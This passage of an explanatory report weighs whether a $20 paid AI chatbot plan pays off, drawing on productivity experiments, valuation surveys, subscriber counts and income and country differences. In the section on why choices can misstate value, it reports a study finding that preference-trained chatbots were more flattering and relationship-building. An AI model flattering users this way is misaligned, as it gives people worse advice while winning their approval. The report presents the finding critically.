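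Because 19 days is a short time, Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary upgrades between Claude models. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). This interval is much narrower than the one for the 19 days, although other differences could have affected the result because these developers chose to switch.

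Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a stronger model would help only those who give it harder tasks.

### Benefits the merge rate could miss

Developers already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged in the week before an upgrade, so the merge rate could have risen by at most 5.5 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied with the code, but not that the code was good.

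Hua also checked outcomes with more room to improve. The share of pull requests merged within an hour, about 77% before the upgrades, didn't clearly change, and neither did the share that failed an automated check.

None of these outcomes measures working time. A developer who finishes a change in one hour instead of two will probably merge it either way. The saving would appear in Hua's data only if the developer used the spare hour to complete more pull requests. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

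That uncertainty is large compared with the price of a subscription. The freelancer in the earlier example codes for 120 hours a month and values an hour at $50. If a better model raised output by 2.4%, the same work would take 2.8 fewer hours, a saving worth about $140. Ignoring the cost of errors, the freelancer needs to save only 24 minutes a month, or 0.3% of the 120 hours, to cover the $20. Hua's results make a large jump in output unlikely, but they don't rule out a gain that would pay for the plan several times over.

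The developers' fallback model was also strong, and they still had Claude Code, which Claude's free version lacks. The study is therefore more useful for deciding whether to pay for an even better model than for choosing between a $20 plan and a free one.

### Stronger models on set tasks

Experiments with set tasks can directly measure how long people take. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use either one of 13 AI models or no AI. Their tasks included revising a financial report and evaluating contracts with suppliers, and took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if an expert rated the result at least five out of seven.

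Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. The reduction was 10.7% for analysis and writing. For tasks that required several steps in other programs, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the reduction was 4.8%, which could be due to chance. Participants had only a text chat with limited tools, so the experiment didn't test today's agents.

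Having any AI at all made a much larger difference than having a newer model. It raised base pay per minute by 81%, which corresponds to cutting a 100-minute task to roughly 55 minutes. A model one year newer would save another 4.4 minutes, so someone whose free model was a year behind the paid one would still get about 91% of the time saving that the paid model provides.

Even the 8% may be too high, because Merali estimated it by counting the group without AI as month zero (November 2022, when ChatGPT was released). Part of the apparent progress between models may therefore be the difference between having AI and not having it.

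Merali's results are consistent with Hua's. Each of the five upgrades Hua studied came six weeks to three months after the older model's release. At 8% a year, three months of progress would save about 2% of a developer's time, too little to distinguish from zero in Hua's data.

Stronger models didn't improve the quality of people's work in Merali's experiment. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7, and people with AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong. The strongest models scored above 6 when they worked alone, so people who used them usually made the result worse. Participants earned more per hour by finishing quickly, which may have encouraged them to stop once the work seemed good enough. A subscriber who rewrites everything may also get faster drafts from a better model without producing better work.

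Less skilled workers may gain more from a stronger model. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, found that they worked 12.3% faster when their model had been trained with ten times as much computing power. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. In the later experiment, the same increase in computing power reduced the time taken by only about 6%, and that result could be due to chance.

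### How far ahead does the paid model have to be?

The 8% estimate roughly indicates how much better a paid model must be to cover its price. The table shows how far ahead of the free model the paid one would have to be if its only advantage were speed. The office workers use AI for 6.4 hours a week, the average calculated earlier for American users.

| User and value of an hour | Work done with AI a month | Extra saving needed | Lead the paid model needs |
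|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writer on fixed fees, $50 | 60 h | 24 min (0.7%) | 1 month |
| Office worker who keeps all the time saved, $30 | 28 h | 40 min (2.4%) | 3.5 months |
| Office worker who keeps a quarter of it, $30 | 28 h | 2 h 40 min (9.5%) | 14 months |
| Household, $14.20 | 13 h | 84 min (11%) | 16 months |
| Occasional user, $30 | 2 h | 40 min (33%) | Almost 5 years |

A better model can't save much time for someone who rarely uses AI. To cover the $20 monthly fee, it would have to save the occasional user a third of the time they spend on AI-assisted work.

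It is hard to say how far the paid version of ChatGPT is ahead of the free one. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reports that paying customers got the first GPT-6 models in September and free users got GPT-6 Luna in October, which puts the free version about a month behind by release date. Luna is also a smaller model than Sol, so its ability may lag by more than a month.

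OpenAI's August test of financial, medical and legal questions gives another comparison, using the previous generation. If 10% of answers from the older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, contained an error, the reductions OpenAI reported would leave errors in 3.8% of the free model's answers and 3.2% of the paid model's. Someone who asked 50 such questions a month would get 0.3 fewer wrong answers a month from the paid model, or about one fewer every three months. If each error wasted an hour of work worth $30, the paid model would save $9 a month, less than half the subscription price.

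### A direct comparison of free and paid ChatGPT

*Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT* (2025) is one of the few studies to compare the free and paid versions directly. Its 36 participants had 70 minutes to write programs with ChatGPT. Half used free models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and half used paid models such as GPT-4o.

Twelve participants did short exercises, and ten of them passed every test, so a better model could hardly have helped. The other 24 worked on larger programs with several connected parts. Nobody passed more than 53% of those tests, and the six highest scorers all used a paid model.

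The paid version's better result may partly reflect who used it. The researchers assigned versions partly according to people's preferences, and people who already paid may have been more experienced with ChatGPT. When the researchers accounted for other factors, such as how participants wrote their prompts, paying was associated with an increase of only 0.018 in the share of tests passed, on a scale from 0 to 1 (interval −0.011 to +0.043). The study had too few people for so many factors to settle how much paying helped.

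The six best participants also spent about three times as long fixing code as generating the first version, which anyone can do with a free chatbot. The study's models are now old, so it is most useful for comparing the short exercises with the larger programs.

Subscribers also have to choose the better options when they need them. The Decoder notes that users largely ignored ChatGPT's earlier menu for switching models and questions whether the newer slider for reasoning time will help them use AI better.

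### Who runs into a limit?

ChatGPT's free users can still run out of extras such as file uploads and Deep Research, which searches many sources and writes a long report. Bonifacic reported in August that free accounts appeared to have moved from limits that reset every five hours to a weekly limit. If so, a user who reaches the limit could wait days for it to reset.

The exact limits are unpublished, so outsiders can't easily tell how many people reach them, but Anthropic has given some figures for changes to its limits. VentureBeat reported that the company expected the weekly limits it introduced in 2025 to affect 5% of users. In March 2026, Anthropic made its five-hour limits run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), an Anthropic employee said about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Claude Pro subscribers were the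 most affected.

Paying doesn't guarantee uninterrupted work. In August, OpenAI restored five-hour limits on Work and Codex for Plus subscribers after a period without them (Android Authority, 2026). Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plans were exempt.

### What an interruption costs

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Some postponed or abandoned tasks. Others accepted lower standards, including a graduate student who stopped polishing emails in English. One participant rearranged their schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took longer.

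Participants also reported benefits. Some understood their work better or felt it was more their own, and two found that asking another person helped more than asking a chatbot. Oh and colleagues didn't measure how much time people lost. They also chose participants who depended on chatbots, most of them students, so the average user would probably have less trouble.

A longer interruption can reduce output. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, the output of novice programmers fell by 15.2%, according to *Beyond Code*, and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced programmers showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of the same ban found that less experienced programmers' output rose, so the evidence on novices is mixed.

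Reaching a free limit is much less disruptive than losing every chatbot, because a user can often wait, continue in text or open a rival's free version. If switching takes five minutes, mostly to upload a file again and explain the task, someone whose time is worth $30 an hour would need to avoid eight interruptions a month to save $20 worth of time. If each interruption meant half an hour of extra work by hand, avoiding two a month would be enough to justify the subscription. An interruption that makes someone miss a client's deadline could cost more than a year's subscription.

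### Which tasks show a difference?

The clearest gain comes from using agents for programming. Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests with command-line agents, even though they already had other AI tools. Hua found a much smaller effect when developers changed models but kept the same agent. But the free version's limited access to Codex may be enough for one small program.

Office tasks that involve several files or programs are another promising use for agents. In Merali's experiment, a text chat raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by $0.34 on tasks that needed other tools, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. One of those tasks involved extracting information from several PDFs of more than 100 pages and running statistical tests. If a chatbot only gives instructions, the user still has to do most of that work. An agent might do it for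 them, but Merali's experiment can't show how much time that would save once the user has checked the results.

Long research reports could also justify the price for people who use up the free allowance. If a report replaces an hour of searching but takes 25 minutes to request and check, it saves 35 minutes. Two extra reports a month would save 70 minutes, worth $35 at $30 an hour. If the free allowance already covered those two reports, paying would add nothing to that saving.

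For long documents and analysis without agents, a stronger model probably cuts working time by a few per cent. That can be worth $20 to someone who does such work for dozens of hours a month, but most users couldn't detect the saving by timing themselves.

The studies give little reason to expect a measurable difference from paying on short, familiar tasks. Nearly everyone in the direct comparison completed the short programming exercises, and a small model was good enough in the tutoring study. The same is probably true of routine emails and simple questions, since a free chatbot already handles them quickly and the user has to write the prompt and read the answer with either version.

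## What are AI tools worth to their users, by their own choices?

Estimating a subscription's value from the hours it saves requires a value for each hour, an allowance for errors and a guess at how much of the saved time the user keeps. Economists can avoid these estimates by asking people for the smallest payment they would take to go without the product, which is called their willingness to accept. In choosing an amount, people can weigh the time they save against the mistakes they have to fix, and include benefits that can't be measured in hours, such as enjoyment.

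Few people could name that payment accurately on the spot, and some might name a high figure as if they were bargaining. A single offer is easier to answer, so the researchers offer each person a randomly chosen amount and record only a yes or a no. One answer reveals little, since someone who refuses $20 might accept $21 or want $2,000. But when many people get different offers, the share who refuse each amount shows how widely their valuations vary.

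### Offering Americans money to go without AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used this method with American adults who had used generative AI at least once or twice. They asked each person whether they would give up tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one of seven amounts: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The March 2026 survey had 1,908 usable responses, roughly 270 for each amount.

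Users would have needed an average of $124.50 to give up AI for the month, but the median was $11.48. So half of users would have given up every AI tool for less than the price of ChatGPT Plus, while a minority valued AI highly enough to raise the average to more than ten times the median.

Both figures had risen since July 2025, when the mean was $98. The paper lists the median for that survey as $3.39 in its results table and $2.27 in its text, but the median at least tripled from either value. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median was 52 cents.

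The March median of $11.48 is low compared with the time savings that workers report. At $14.20 an hour, the value of free time in the earlier examples, it is worth about 49 minutes, while most of the broader studies of office workers found savings of 5 to 10 hours a month. The two findings may still be consistent, because only about half of the people in the survey used AI for work, and an employee who saves five hours but keeps a fifth of them gains one hour of free time, worth $14.20.

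To estimate a national total, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the mean by 12 months and by an estimated 115 million American users. This gave a consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, of $172 billion a year. The surplus is large compared with the companies' sales because most users pay little or nothing. The researchers estimated that consumer revenue from generative AI was about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025, less than a tenth of the American surplus. Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, against US revenue of about $7 billion, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

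*What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that tracks the surveys, puts the estimate for July 2026 at $183 billion. All of the growth since March came from new users, because the average valuation per user fell slightly. The new users may need AI less than earlier ones, which would lower the average even if nobody had changed their mind.

### How yes-or-no answers become a dollar value

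The researchers fitted a curve to the answers, using a standard formula for yes-or-no choices called a logit:

**share who accept an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β × ln p))**

The constants α and β set the curve's position and steepness. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the offer, raising the offer from $10 to $20 changes the value in brackets by as much as raising it from $100 to $200.

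The median is the offer that half of users would accept. The formula gives one half when α + β × ln p is zero, so the median is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, calculated by adding up the share of users who would refuse at each dollar from $0 to $500. For example, if 44% would refuse $20, the twentieth dollar adds about 44 cents to the mean.

The published mean and median imply an α of about −1.0 and a β of about 0.41. For a $20 offer, α + β × ln p is about 0.23, so 56% of users would accept and 44% would refuse. The table shows the same calculation for every offer.

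| Offer for a month without AI | Estimated share who would refuse, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The paper's other results allow two checks on the curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that acceptance rose by 8.4 to 8.7 percentage points for each one-unit rise in ln p, and the constants above imply about 8.5, so doubling an offer persuades only about six more people in 100. The curve fits less well at $500, where it predicts that 18% would refuse but only 12% did. That 12% is the only observed share the researchers give as a number. The curve may also be off at $20, where chance alone could move the observed share by about six points in either direction, so it is safer to say that somewhat under half of users would refuse $20. The same calculation for July 2025 gives about a third, whichever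 median is correct.

The mean is much less certain than the share at $20. About $60 of the $124.50 comes from offers between $200 and $500, which fewer than a quarter of users would refuse. The researchers also counted no value above $500. If the 12% who refused $500 would all have required $1,000, the mean would be $60 higher.

### Why refusing $20 isn't a reason to pay $20

The offer was for giving up every AI tool, including the free ones, which someone who cancels a subscription still has. The 44% figure therefore doesn't show how many users should buy a $20 plan. Only 25.5% of people in the survey had a paid plan of any kind. Even if all of them would have refused $20, about 18 in every 100 users would have refused it while using only free tools.

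The subscription fee also complicates the answers. As the Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out, people who give up a product also stop paying for it. A subscriber who accepts $20 to go without AI for a month also saves the $20 fee, so they are $40 better off in cash. A subscriber who refuses the $20 must therefore value the tools at more than $40 a month before subtracting the fee, provided they considered that saving. Some probably didn't, since the month was to start the next morning and they had already paid for part of it.

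The table shows how the answer to a $20 offer can differ from the right decision about a $20 plan. The values are invented.

| User | Monthly value of the free tools | Value the $20 plan adds | Least they would accept to give up all AI | Answer to a $20 offer | Is the plan worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | $60 | $5 | $60 | No | No |
| Subscriber who needs agents | $5 | $25 | $10 | Yes | Yes |
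| Subscriber who mostly chats | $50 | $10 | $40 | No | No |

The subscriber who mostly chats gets a lot from AI but would be $10 a month better off with the free version. The subscriber who needs agents gains only $10 a month after paying the fee, but would gain just $5 with the free version.

A more useful survey would offer subscribers money to use only free versions for a month. Subscribers already face a similar choice at every renewal, when they can save $20 by cancelling.

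### Frequent users value AI most

How often people use AI predicts how much they value it far better than whether they have a paid plan. After adjusting for other differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median valuation was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users. It was $9.10 higher for people who used AI for work, and only $2.90 higher for people with a paid plan. Regular use may not be the cause of the higher valuations, since people who find AI useful have more reason to use it.

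A paid plan may add more than $2.90 in value, because that figure compares people who use AI equally often and so leaves out any benefit from being able to use AI more. Subscribers' valuations are also net of the fee. If a subscriber who pays $20 has a valuation $2.90 higher than an otherwise similar free user's, the plan would be worth about $22.90 a month to them, slightly more than it costs. But the survey counted people as subscribers even when an employer paid, and the $20 shouldn't be added for them. People who expect to gain more from a plan are also more likely to buy one, so the plan itself may not account for the whole difference.

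People who used AI for technical help (such as programming or data analysis), information, practical guidance or self-expression valued it more. Using it to write or make images had no clear link to how much people valued it. People were valuing AI as a whole, so these differences don't show which uses benefit most from a paid plan.

People who used several AI tools didn't have clearly higher valuations than those who used one, and valuations didn't clearly differ between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers suggest the tools may be close substitutes for the average user, which would make a rival's free version a good alternative to paying.

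### How many users pay

About one in 12 of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. At a briefing in early December 2026, OpenAI said it had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The subscriber total includes business subscriptions, but OpenAI didn't say how many.

The share of users who pay has grown during 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about 5.6%. Including the more than 9 million paying business users it also reported raises the share to about 6.6%, which is a fairer comparison with December's 8.3%. In July 2025 the company had about 35 million subscribers, roughly 5% of weekly users, according to Pakistan Today's *OpenAI projects 220 million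 weekly paying ChatGPT users by 2030, report*. The same article says OpenAI projected 8.5% by 2030, which the company has nearly reached already if business subscriptions count.

Fewer than one in 12 users pay $20 a month themselves, because that figure includes staff whose employers pay and probably people on cheaper plans such as ChatGPT Go.

The 25.5% in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey is three times as high because it covers paid plans from any company, includes employers' plans, and describes only the United States. The respondents also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may be keener on digital tools than most Americans.

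Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed Middlebury College students between December 2024 and February 2025 for *Generative AI in Higher Education* and found that only 11.4% of those who used AI paid for it. They cite the same figure for access to paid ChatGPT in a survey of students in many countries, and a higher one, 29.7%, at Harvard. Only 10% of Middlebury students knew that the college gave them Microsoft Copilot for free, so some may have been paying for features they already had.

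A paid plan may be worth its price even if few people buy it, because people who have never tried one can't easily judge what it would add. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. A person might refuse $20 to give up a feature and still be unwilling to pay $10 for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured willingness to accept because respondents already had access to AI, but a free user considering Plus is deciding whether to pay for something they don't have.

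### Experiments with bids

Researchers can use a kind of auction called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to measure what people would pay. Each person states the most they would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than that amount, the person buys at the drawn price. Otherwise, they buy nothing.

This makes an honest bid the best one. Someone who values a month's access at $12 but bids $15 might have to pay $14 and lose $2. If they bid $9, they could miss a chance to buy at $10 and gain $2. The method works only if people believe they will really have to pay.

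In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants rated texts from different AI models, then could bid up to $15 of bonus money for premium access to the model they preferred. The researchers framed this like a small purchase or subscription upgrade, but they advise treating the bids as hypothetical or only weakly tied to real money. The bids are therefore poor evidence of what people would pay with their own money.

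In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people in 52 countries for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four chatbots. The payments were again hypothetical. Participants had talked to all four side by side without knowing which was which. The chatbots were versions of Meta's Llama models that differed mainly in how the researchers had adapted them to people's preferences. Participants were therefore choosing between styles of reply, without the higher usage limits or agents that make up much of a $20 plan.

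Participants in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues paid for their bids with real money, from a fixed sum that everyone received. But each bid was for a single use of the tool, and even with real money involved, the bids depended only weakly on how often the tool failed.

None of these experiments sold people a month of a $20 plan, and a few minutes with a chatbot may not be enough for them to judge what a month of access is worth.

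### Why choices can misstate value

Nobody in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey had to give up AI or received the money, so respondents lost nothing by refusing it. People often state higher values when the choice isn't real, which would make 44% too high. The same problem affects METR's question about giving up pay to keep AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such bias was probably present in each survey, which makes the rise since 2025 more reliable than the level in either year.

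Other features of the survey could make the valuations too low. Many people now get AI answers from search engines and customer service chatbots, and may not have counted those as tools they would lose. The questionnaire also asked about giving up "any AI tool", which some may have read as giving up just one. People can also put off some tasks for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people might want more than 12 times the monthly amount to go without AI for a year.

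Habit is harder to correct for, because it also affects choices involving real money. Someone who opens a chatbot out of habit may refuse $50 to stop for a month, even though they would hardly miss it. In the South Korean diary study, some frequent users felt they understood their work better during four days without chatbots. The Stanford researchers say their estimate of total surplus leaves out harms such as "digital addiction."

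People may also pay for qualities that don't help them. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment preferred the models trained on people's ratings, which were more flattering and more likely to build a relationship with the user. The researchers worry that people reward these traits in a short test even though the traits could harm them over time. A subscriber who likes a chatbot because it praises their drafts may be getting worse advice.

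The other plans on offer can also change what people choose. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, ran four experiments in which 1,063 people made hypothetical choices between chatbot plans. When they added an ad-supported plan with full features between the free and paid versions, free users tended to move up to it and subscribers tended to move down. When they added two such plans, free users still moved up, but subscribers were more likely to keep what they had. The paid version was the same in both cases, so some subscribers' choices depended on the alternatives as much as on what the plan was worth to them.

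Forgotten renewals are another reason not to treat every payment as a sign of value. A person who needs Plus for two months but doesn't remember to cancel until after six has paid $80 for four months they didn't want. If they had stopped opening the app, OpenAI would still count them as a subscriber but not as a weekly user. The estimate that one in 12 weekly users pays could therefore be slightly too high. If a tenth of the 100 million subscribers didn't use ChatGPT in a given week, the paying share of weekly users would be 7.5% instead of 8.3%. There is no good public estimate of how many subscriptions continue because people forget to cancel.

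Inertia also keeps some people on the free version who would gain from paying. Free users and subscribers can both learn more from a month on the other plan than from how they feel about their current one. A subscriber who cancels Plus finds out which tasks the free version can't do, and then has to decide whether to buy Plus again.

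## How do income and country change the answer?

A higher wage makes each saved hour worth more and the $20 price easier to afford. For someone who works full time, $20 is 0.8% of a month's pay before tax at $15 an hour, compared with 0.15% at $75 an hour. If the plan doesn't help, a low-paid worker has also given up something more important to pay for it.

People with less experience often gain more on each task, as novices did in the customer-support study. But someone who earns $15 an hour has to save three times as many hours as someone who earns $45 to gain the same amount of money. Weaker performers also don't always gain more, since AI advice made their businesses do worse in the Kenyan trial.

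### An experiment in Argentina

Most studies of who gains from AI compare people in the same occupation, who tend to have similar schooling. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compared people with different levels of education on the same task. The online experiment ran between September and November 2025 with 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. The 520 in the less educated group had finished secondary school and completed less than half of any further course. The other 654 had completed more than half of one.

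Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to find the cause in a short report and write a reply that explained it and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI.

The table shows scores in standard deviations, measured from the average of the less educated group without AI.

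| Result | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Minutes taken without AI | 10.7 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| Minutes taken with AI | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| Later questions, no AI during the task | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, AI during the task | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in task scores between less and more educated people, and the remaining gap of 0.14 could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. They also kept a little of their gain on the later questions, although more educated people were still ahead.

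Some of the gap probably remained because the two groups used the assistant differently. The chat logs show that people in both groups sent about three messages each, but more educated people gave more detailed instructions. Less educated people were ten percentage points more likely to paste in the assistant's text as their whole answer.

AI evened out the quality of the two groups' work but not the time it took. It saved the less educated group about 9% of their time and the more educated group about 15%, though that difference could be due to chance. The minimum wage in Argentina was 1,610 pesos an hour, or about $1.16, so a worker on that wage needed a little over 17 hours to earn $20. At a 9% saving, they would have to do about 190 hours of work like this a month to save that much time, which is more than a full-time job provides.

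Better work could be worth far more than the minutes saved, but only if an employer or client pays more for it. The experiment also compared AI with no AI, using an older model than the one in today's free version of ChatGPT. A less educated worker might therefore get much of the same improvement without paying for a subscription.

Cruces and colleagues cite other experiments in which AI narrowed performance gaps. Among 758 management consultants, it improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. But they also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers got most of the gain, so it is hard to predict from the task alone who will benefit most.

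### Richer and younger people use AI more

People who could gain a lot from AI don't benefit if they never use it. The browsing records that Blank and colleagues used to study household chores also show who had tried ChatGPT on a home computer.

| Households | Had used ChatGPT by the end of 2023 | By the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Youngest group | 14.1% | 24.1% |
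| Oldest group | 6.3% | 10.6% |

The gap in ChatGPT use between high- and low-income households widened from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, and the gap between young and old widened from 7.8 to 13.5. But the relative gap between income groups shrank slightly. High-income households were 1.7 times as likely as low-income ones to have used ChatGPT at the end of 2023, and 1.5 times as likely a year later. The youngest group remained a little over twice as likely as the oldest to have used it.

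The lack of data on phones may matter more for households without a good computer. For *Americans and AI 2026*, a newer survey that covers all devices, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. They found that 41% of people with lower incomes used chatbots, compared with 49% of those with middle incomes and 66% of those with upper incomes. Usage was 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those aged 65 or over. These gaps were still large, but the surveys measure different things, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gaps have grown since 2024.

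Differences in what people do online seem to explain little of why richer households adopt ChatGPT more than low-income ones. In 2021, before its release, richer households spent 11.2% of their browsing time on sites whose activities ChatGPT could mostly help with, compared with 10.0% for low-income households. Based on the study's estimate of how such browsing affects adoption, that difference explains only about 0.2 percentage points of the 7-point adoption gap.

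Education may matter more than income in whether people use AI. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of 7,209 adults from June 2025. The share living in households that used AI rose from 39% in the lowest income group to 76% in the highest. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, the top income group was still 21 percentage points more likely to use AI than the bottom one. People with graduate degrees were 26 points more likely to use it than those who had never attended college.

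Among AI users, however, income barely predicted how many purposes they used it for, except in the top income group. Ford and Ford conclude that the divide has more to do with skills than affordability. That is plausible for AI in general because anyone can use a free version, but it doesn't show that people on low incomes can easily afford a $20 plan.

High earners also use AI more at work. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites a Focaldata poll of American and British workers in which more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. Focaldata reports that fewer than one in five workers overall did so.

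Among people who had used AI, 53% of those with household incomes above $150,000 said it made them more productive, compared with 30% of those below $25,000, according to Census data that Bailey cites. But in an Anthropic survey of 81,000 Claude users, the highest- and lowest-paid workers reported the largest gains. Low-paid workers often said AI let them do tasks they couldn't do before.

A worker with higher wages and heavier use can gain more from a subscription even if it saves them a smaller share of their time. In a hypothetical example, one worker earns $45 an hour and uses AI for 30 hours a month, and a $20 plan saves 5% of that time compared with the free version. The hour and a half saved is worth $67.50. Another worker earns $15 an hour and uses AI for ten hours a month, and the plan saves 10% of that time. The hour saved is worth $15, which is less than the plan's price.

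### Why income barely affects what users say AI is worth

In the survey that offered people money to go without AI for a month, income was only weakly linked to their answers, although high earners might be expected to demand much more if they use AI more and their time is worth more. People with higher incomes were slightly less likely to accept an offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this link halved, and could be due to chance, once they accounted for how people used AI.

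The survey excluded anyone who had never used AI, so income can strongly affect who becomes a user even if it has little effect on how much users value AI. Suppose users in every income group would need an average of $124.50 a month to give up AI, which was the survey's overall average. If 41% of lower-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults use it, as in the February survey, and nonusers get no value from it, the average value per adult is $51 in the lower group and $82 in the upper group, entirely because more lower-income adults are nonusers.

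Low-income people who start using AI may also have a particular need for it. The results for age fit that explanation, since older people were less likely to use AI, but older users valued it more than younger users.

Turning down the same amount of money is also a bigger sacrifice for people who have less. The typical user would have given up AI for $11.48 a month, which is about 0.6% of income for someone on $25,000 a year and 0.1% for someone on $150,000. A low-income user who refuses that offer may value AI a lot and still be unable to afford $20 a month for a better version.

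### The same price in poorer countries

The answer varies much more between countries than among most American workers. The table compares the median American employee, a minimum-wage worker in Argentina and an average business owner from the Kenyan trial. The last row shows a hypothetical worker in a low-income country who earns $100 a month. All the figures assume a full-time month of 173 hours.

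| Person | Monthly earnings | Hourly earnings | $20 as a share of earnings | Break-even time, all time kept | Half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median US employee, 2025 | $4,250 | $24.51 | 0.5% | 49 min | 1 h 38 min |
| Minimum-wage worker in Argentina, 2025 | $200 | $1.16 | 10% | 17 h | 35 h |
| Business owner in the Kenyan trial, 2023 | $135 | $0.78 | 15% | 26 h | 51 h |
| Illustrative worker in a low-income country | $100 | $0.58 | 20% | 35 h | 69 h |

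These rows use different measures of income (a median, a legal minimum and an average profit), so they show only the rough size of the differences. Someone in Argentina who earned three times the minimum wage would break even in just under six hours, which is still about seven times as long as the median American would take.

In March 2026, about 61% of people who had used AI at work in the previous week said their work would have taken at least an hour longer without it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). An hour a week is worth $106 a month at the median US wage, but about $5 at Argentina's minimum wage. At that minimum wage, a $20 plan that saved an hour a week wouldn't pay for itself even if the free version saved no time.

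A freelancer who sells work abroad may earn far more than the local wage. At $10 an hour, the plan pays for itself if it saves two hours a month that the freelancer can sell. But fees may fall, as in the earlier translation example. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, reports that most used generative AI and that most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Their accounts suggest that when clients use the same tools, prices come to be based on how long the work takes with AI. If lower fees halve the value of the time saved, the plan must save four hours a month to break even.

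Paying by the task may suit people on low wages better than a monthly plan. At the rates described earlier, a typical Codex task costs about 8 to 60 cents. For someone who earns $1.16 an hour, a task pays for itself if it saves 4 to 31 minutes, depending on its price. That person could pay for a few valuable tasks a month without needing to save the 17 hours that would justify a $20 subscription.

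Liu and Wang, cited by Ford and Ford, found that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the world's ChatGPT traffic. The price of a subscription can't be the main reason, because ChatGPT has a free version. Poor internet access and a lack of computers or relevant skills are more likely explanations.

### Cheaper plans, free years and advertising

AI companies have offered lower prices in some poorer countries. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) put at less than $5. The price was the same a year later, according to *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026). Americans pay $8 a month for Go.

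If someone in India earns 100 rupees an hour, Go breaks even when it saves them four hours a month, while a $20 plan would have to save at least 16. Those four hours would have to come mostly from the extra file uploads, extra images and longer memory that Go adds to the free version. A student who works through long readings every day might save that much time, but someone who mainly asks questions is unlikely to.

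OpenAI also offered people in India a free year of Go from 4 November 2025. The offer required payment details, and Deccan Herald's *OpenAI ChatGPT Go now available free in India* (2025) warned that the company would automatically charge 399 rupees a month once the year ended. Anyone who signed up on the first day was due to start paying on 5 November 2026. By then, the free version had improved so much that some of them had less reason to keep Go.

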